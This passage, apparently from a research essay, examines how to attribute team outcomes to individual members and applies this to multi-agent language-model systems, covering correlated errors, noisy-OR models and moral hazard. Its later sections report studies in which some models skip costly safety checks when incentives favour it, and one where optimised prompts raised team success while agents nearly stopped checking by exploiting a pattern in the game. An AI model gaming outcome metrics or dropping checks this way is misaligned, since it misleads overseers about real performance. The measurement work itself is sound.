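surplus = team's actual score − score predicted from its members' solo results

If a person's teams keep doing better than predicted, even though the teammates change at random, that person is probably the reason. Weidmann and Deming used a random-effects model to separate these lasting differences between people from luck. A person one standard deviation above average in this respect raised the team's score by 0.129 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of an equal advantage in skill at the task itself. Only 2.6% of 5,000 simulated random reassignments of people to teams produced a larger effect.

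The effect rose to 0.244 when it included the members' solo skill. That figure suits attribution better because it covers everything a person adds to the team.

The experiment is better evidence that such people exist than that four teams are enough to identify them. Weidmann and Deming tested their estimates for individuals on a code-breaking task that had played no part in calculating those estimates. Among 85 teams, those with higher average estimates did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.185).

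In *What Drives Team Success?*, Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in about 1.6 million team matches of the online strategy game Age of Empires 2. They predicted each result from the players' speed, solo ratings and experience. Over half of the matches, they averaged how far each player's team results differed from these predictions, then used the averages to predict the other half. A team one standard deviation better on this measure than its opponents had 54% higher odds of winning, which would raise its chance in an even match from 50% to about 60%.

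Elbert and colleagues needed at least 25 matches per player for a reliable estimate, and only 23% of the players had that many. Players could also join with friends, so the teams were only partly random. They interpret the effect as social skill, but it would also include any skill at team games that solo games don't test.

Expert ratings of individual members are not a safe substitute for these designs. Brox and Lechner (2024), in *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations*, studied ten seasons of German professional football. They measured how well a player's teammates turned chances into goals, which the player could hardly control. When teammates had shot at their best rather than their worst, managers were 13% less likely to drop the player from the next starting line-up, and journalists rated the player almost 11% higher. Someone reading an AI team's trace may also judge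 an agent by its teammates' results, but a developer can hide the final result from that reader, which is impossible with a journalist watching a football match.

### What an agent's estimated effect belongs to

In all of these studies, the effect belongs to a person. "Agent C" could mean a language model, the model with a particular prompt, that combination in one role, or a single session with its own memory. Suppose a developer estimates that a coding agent adds 0.35 to its team's failure rate, then tries two variations:

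| Coder | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|
| Model X with prompt P | 0.35 |
| Model X with prompt Q | 0.12 |
| Model Y with prompt P | 0.33 |

The failures come mainly from the prompt, so buying a better model would waste money. Whether the model or the prompt is at fault also matters if someone has to pay for the failures, because one company may have built the model and another written the prompt. If the developer had only used model X with prompt P, they could not separate the effects of the two from the data, just as they can't separate the effects of two agents that always work together.

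*SocialGym* (2026) rates language models that play social games, while *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* rates prompts. Either kind of rating may not hold when the model or prompt is used in another role. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) points out that the same two models can behave differently depending on which one plans and which carries out the plan.

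Rating individual copies of an agent is usually pointless. Suppose a company runs 20 identical agents that keep no memory between runs, and each has a 20% chance of failing on any run. After 50 runs each, the luckiest copy will typically have failed about 10% of the time and the unluckiest about 31%. Replacing the unluckiest with a fresh copy would not lower the expected failure rate. Copies that keep their own memories can diverge, and then it makes sense to rate them separately.

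A provider's update can change an agent overnight, whereas people usually change slowly. If an agent failed in 10% of 300 runs before an update and 30% of 100 runs after it, its overall failure rate of 15% matches neither version.

TrueSkill has a partial remedy, which *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* uses for its prompts. Before each new result, TrueSkill adds a fixed amount to the variance of every skill estimate, so old results gradually count for less. This suits slow changes better than sudden ones. When the developer knows the date of an update, it is better to treat the new version as a separate agent and shrink its estimate toward the old version's record. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks every week would help catch updates the provider did not announce.

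### Agents that never change roles

Members of human teams sometimes change roles, as when footballers switch position or political parties swap ministries. A planning agent usually stays a planner because its prompt and tools suit no other job. The developer can then compare agents only with others in the same role.

*TeamBench* (2026) comes closest to a full rotation. It assigns three language models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to the roles of planner, executor and verifier in every possible way. A model can fill more than one role, so there are 27 teams, and each attempts the same 25 tasks.

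This makes 675 runs, and each model fills each role in 225 of them. If two models each succeeded about half the time as planner, the standard error of the difference in their success rates would be about 4.7 percentage points, assuming the runs are independent, so the developer could detect a difference of about 10 points. Adding more teams would not help if the 25 tasks were unlike the ones the developer cares about.

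In this design, the developer moves language models between roles but keeps each role's instructions the same. The results can therefore show that one model is a worse verifier than another, but not whether the verifier's instructions are bad for every model. To test that, the developer would have to vary the instructions as well.

### When copies fail together

Two copies of a language model share nearly all their blind spots, while two people with the same training may share some. Suppose each copy makes a fatal error on 20% of tasks. The pair would fail on 36% of tasks if the errors were independent, but on only 20% if both copies always erred on the same tasks. The noisy-OR model assumes independence, so a developer who fitted it to the pair's 20% failure rate would conclude that each copy errs on only about 10.6% of tasks (1 − √0.8).

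The assumption can also make an agent look bad just because it is different. Suppose the two copies, X1 and X2, are joined by agent Y, which is built on another language model. Y also errs on 20% of tasks, independently of the copies.

| Pair | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 20% |
| X1 and Y | 36% |
| X2 and Y | 36% |

The noisy-OR model fits these figures perfectly with an error rate of 10.6% for each copy and 28.4% for Y. Y therefore appears nearly three times as error-prone as the others, although all three err equally often. Running each agent alone would expose the mistake. Running all three together would also expose it, because the fitted model predicts that the full team will fail on 42.8% of tasks, but the team fails on 36%.

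Y does add more failures to this team than either copy, since its errors fall on tasks that the copies get right, but this depends on how the agents are combined. A majority vote, as in the earlier example, works better when the agents' errors fall on different tasks.

### How strongly language models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even from different developers.

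These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happens with 15 frontier models. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and on 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% of each. If the models' errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened.

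Other studies measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors match exactly:

| Study | Task | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates | 0.73–0.91 | 0.37–0.60 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | Judging answers | – | 0.16–0.60 |
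| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasting | – | 0.74–0.82 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for what such a correlation costs:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between them. At the forecasting study's average correlation of 0.77, three language models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would provide as much as about 2.1.

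Choosing models from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

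Shared errors also weaken checks within a team. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A verifier can make this mistake during a run, and so can a language model that reads the trace afterwards to identify which agent caused the failure.

Almost all of these measurements of error correlation come from models that answered standalone questions without interacting. Errors may be more correlated or less correlated among agents that search, write code and correct one another, so a developer should measure the correlation on the actual tasks instead of relying on these figures.

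### Allowing for shared errors

The simplest correction is to record which task each run attempted. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that errors by copies of the same model were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03) after controlling for the question and the batch of runs. The copies erred together because some questions were hard for that model, not because one copy's chance errors affected another's. The batch mattered because some batches used a different prompt. When the analysis ignored this, the correlation for one model was 0.65.

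A developer can therefore estimate a separate error rate for each language model on each task and treat copies of the same model as independent within a task. A single difficulty score per task is not enough, because a task hard for model X may be easy for model Y. This approach needs several attempts at every task, which is usually practical with agents but rarely possible with people.

If there are too few attempts for that, the developer can model the shared part directly, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does. Each agent gets a hidden score on each task:

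score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × own noise

U is a random value that all the agents share on that task, and an agent errs if its score falls below a threshold set by its error rate. With ρ at 0.5, two agents that each err on 20% of tasks both err on about 8.7%, so at least one errs, and the pair fails, on about 31%. The pair would fail on 20% of tasks if the agents' errors were identical and on 36% if they were independent.

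The developer also needs solo runs, because one pair's failure rate can't determine both ρ and the error rates. A rate of 20%, for example, also fits two independent agents that each err on 10.6% of tasks. Even with solo runs, the shared-factor model can badly underestimate how often all the agents fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* fitted this kind of model to the average correlation between 15 language models. In the two tests, the fit predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% and 0.50% of questions, but the actual rate was 3%. The exact gap is uncertain because all 15 were wrong on only 22 questions, but a developer who needs to know how often every safeguard fails at once should count those cases directly.

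### Hidden effort

The economists Alchian and Demsetz (1972) gave the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Someone who sees only the total weight loaded can't tell how hard each man worked, so each has a reason to work less hard. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was a supervisor who watches the team and keeps whatever is left after paying the others, and so has a reason to watch carefully.

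Holmström (1982) showed that the problem remains even if the members share everything they produce. Suppose three workers split their income equally, and an extra hour of work by one of them earns the team $30 and costs that worker the equivalent of $15 in tiredness and lost free time. The hour is worthwhile for the team, but the worker receives only $10 for it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, states the general condition, where α is the worker's share:

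α × gain to the team < cost to the worker < gain to the team

Whenever this holds, self-interested workers do too little. Changing the shares can't fix this for everyone, because each worker would need to receive the full $30 and there is only $30 to divide. One solution is for an outside owner to pay each member a bonus only if the team reaches a target that requires everyone's effort, so a worker who slacks loses the whole bonus.

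The measurement problem in the cargo example would be the same if two machines lifted the cargo, because it doesn't depend on motives. The prediction that members will slack assumes that they dislike effort and want money, as people do. A language model earns no wages and doesn't get tired. But a developer can create a similar conflict by rewarding an agent for its own results, or by penalising it for using too many tokens when a careful check would mainly help another agent.

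If effort does fall in larger teams, the developer's estimate of an agent's contribution from its work in pairs would be wrong for teams of five. Bonhomme's factor for team size can account for this if every member reduces effort equally, but not if only some do.

### Whether language models hold back in groups

Malenfant tested language models in a game where two agents can help each other at their own expense. Each agent has to choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a small reward from its own task. It can then post an anonymous warning.

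In one version, Malenfant used a scripted partner and varied the agent's share of the team reward. The team reward was worth 1 point in total and the agent's own task 0.35 points. Helping was always better for the team, but it was better for the agent only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee (0.45 with a fee of 0.10, for example).

GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when its share was just above this threshold and never when it was just below. Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 404 of 405 decisions just above the threshold and none of 405 just below. By contrast, when helping left the agent worse off, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46% of the time and Fable 5 98%, although both understood the payoffs.

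These results show that some models follow private incentives very closely when a prompt spells them out, but not that a model slacks when its prompt asks it to help the team. Behaviour also depended heavily on the setting, so it would be a mistake to give a language model one fixed score for effort. When two copies of Fable 5 played the full game with a fee of 0.15, they looked for each other's unsafe option only 5.6% of the time, even though both would have scored higher if both had helped.

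Another of Malenfant's tests shows how a good group outcome can hide a lack of effort by individual agents. An automated method rewrote the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score in the game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid to find out which option was unsafe fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. Ratings based only on the original outcomes would have been excellent, even though the agents had almost stopped checking.

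Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report what they call cognitive loafing. They told language models that simulated colleagues agreed on a wrong answer. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in on any of the three benchmarks. Much of this effect is conformity rather than reduced effort, because the models often did the work and then deferred to the group. In one condition, their reasoning was valid in 68% of cases, but their final answers were right in only 23%.

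*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is named after the finding that each person contributes less as a group grows, for example when pulling on a rope. In the study, up to 30 copies of a small language model debated their answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of 30 agents were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. On mathematics problems, more agents switched from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse, yet the teams did no better than agents that reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's. The extra agents added little because they came to agree with each other, which can happen without any of them trying less hard.

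*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit which found that most reported group effects among language-model agents disappear or reverse under proper controls, so reports of loafing also call for caution. A better test of loafing would give an agent the same job alone and in teams of several sizes, with the same instructions and no messages from teammates, and count its searches and checks.

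### Statistical models of agent teams

No published study seems to have fitted a multiple-membership model, or a team rating such as adjusted plus-minus, to the outcomes of AI agents that moved between teams. *COSAC* comes close, but its regression estimates the effects of different actions within a team. *TeamBench* has suitable data because its rosters vary systematically and every run has an outcome.

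*SocialGym* shows why existing ratings of language models don't fill the gap. It uses the *Bradley–Terry* model, which predicts the result of a contest from the difference between two ratings:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i)/400))

*SocialGym* rates language models by how they did against each other in competitive games. Each model took part in 1,012 episodes of these games, and a 100-point rating advantage gives about a 64% chance of winning. The ratings exclude the four cooperation and coordination games. For those, *SocialGym* reports which agent scored higher than another, but an agent can outscore its partner even when the two fail together.

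### Experiments that are impractical with people

The lack of published examples is surprising, because AI agents suit these methods better than people do. Weidmann and Deming paid each participant who completed the study $100 and took about four months to run the group sessions. They also had to write several versions of every task, because people remember problems they have already solved, and they had to limit how often the same people met. A developer can erase an agent's memory and give it the same task with the same teammates as many times as necessary.

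Using the same tasks for every agent also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. Agent A fails on 10% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones, and agent B fails on 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. If each agent gets its own random tasks, some of the difference between them will come from one agent getting more hard tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks removes this noise, so the developer needs about 37% fewer runs for the same precision.

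The developer can even replace an agent with an exact copy of itself. This swap has no real effect, so any change in the failure rate is due to chance and shows how large such changes can be. If replacing agent C with a different agent changes the failure rate no more than replacing it with a copy, the developer has no good evidence against C.

Weidmann and Deming's design would also work well for separating agents that do their own job badly from agents that make their teammates do worse. The exception is agents that have no task they can do alone.

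These advantages are mostly limited to developers who control the whole system, since another company's agent may have a memory that only that company can erase.

Copying agents also doesn't create more kinds of agent. Weidmann and Deming could estimate how much people differ because they had 255 of them. A developer with three language models can measure those three very precisely but will learn little about how much language models differ in general. Even if the models' contributions were measured without error and followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between models would run from about half of the observed value to more than six times that value. More runs of the same three models would not narrow the interval, so the developer would have to test more models.
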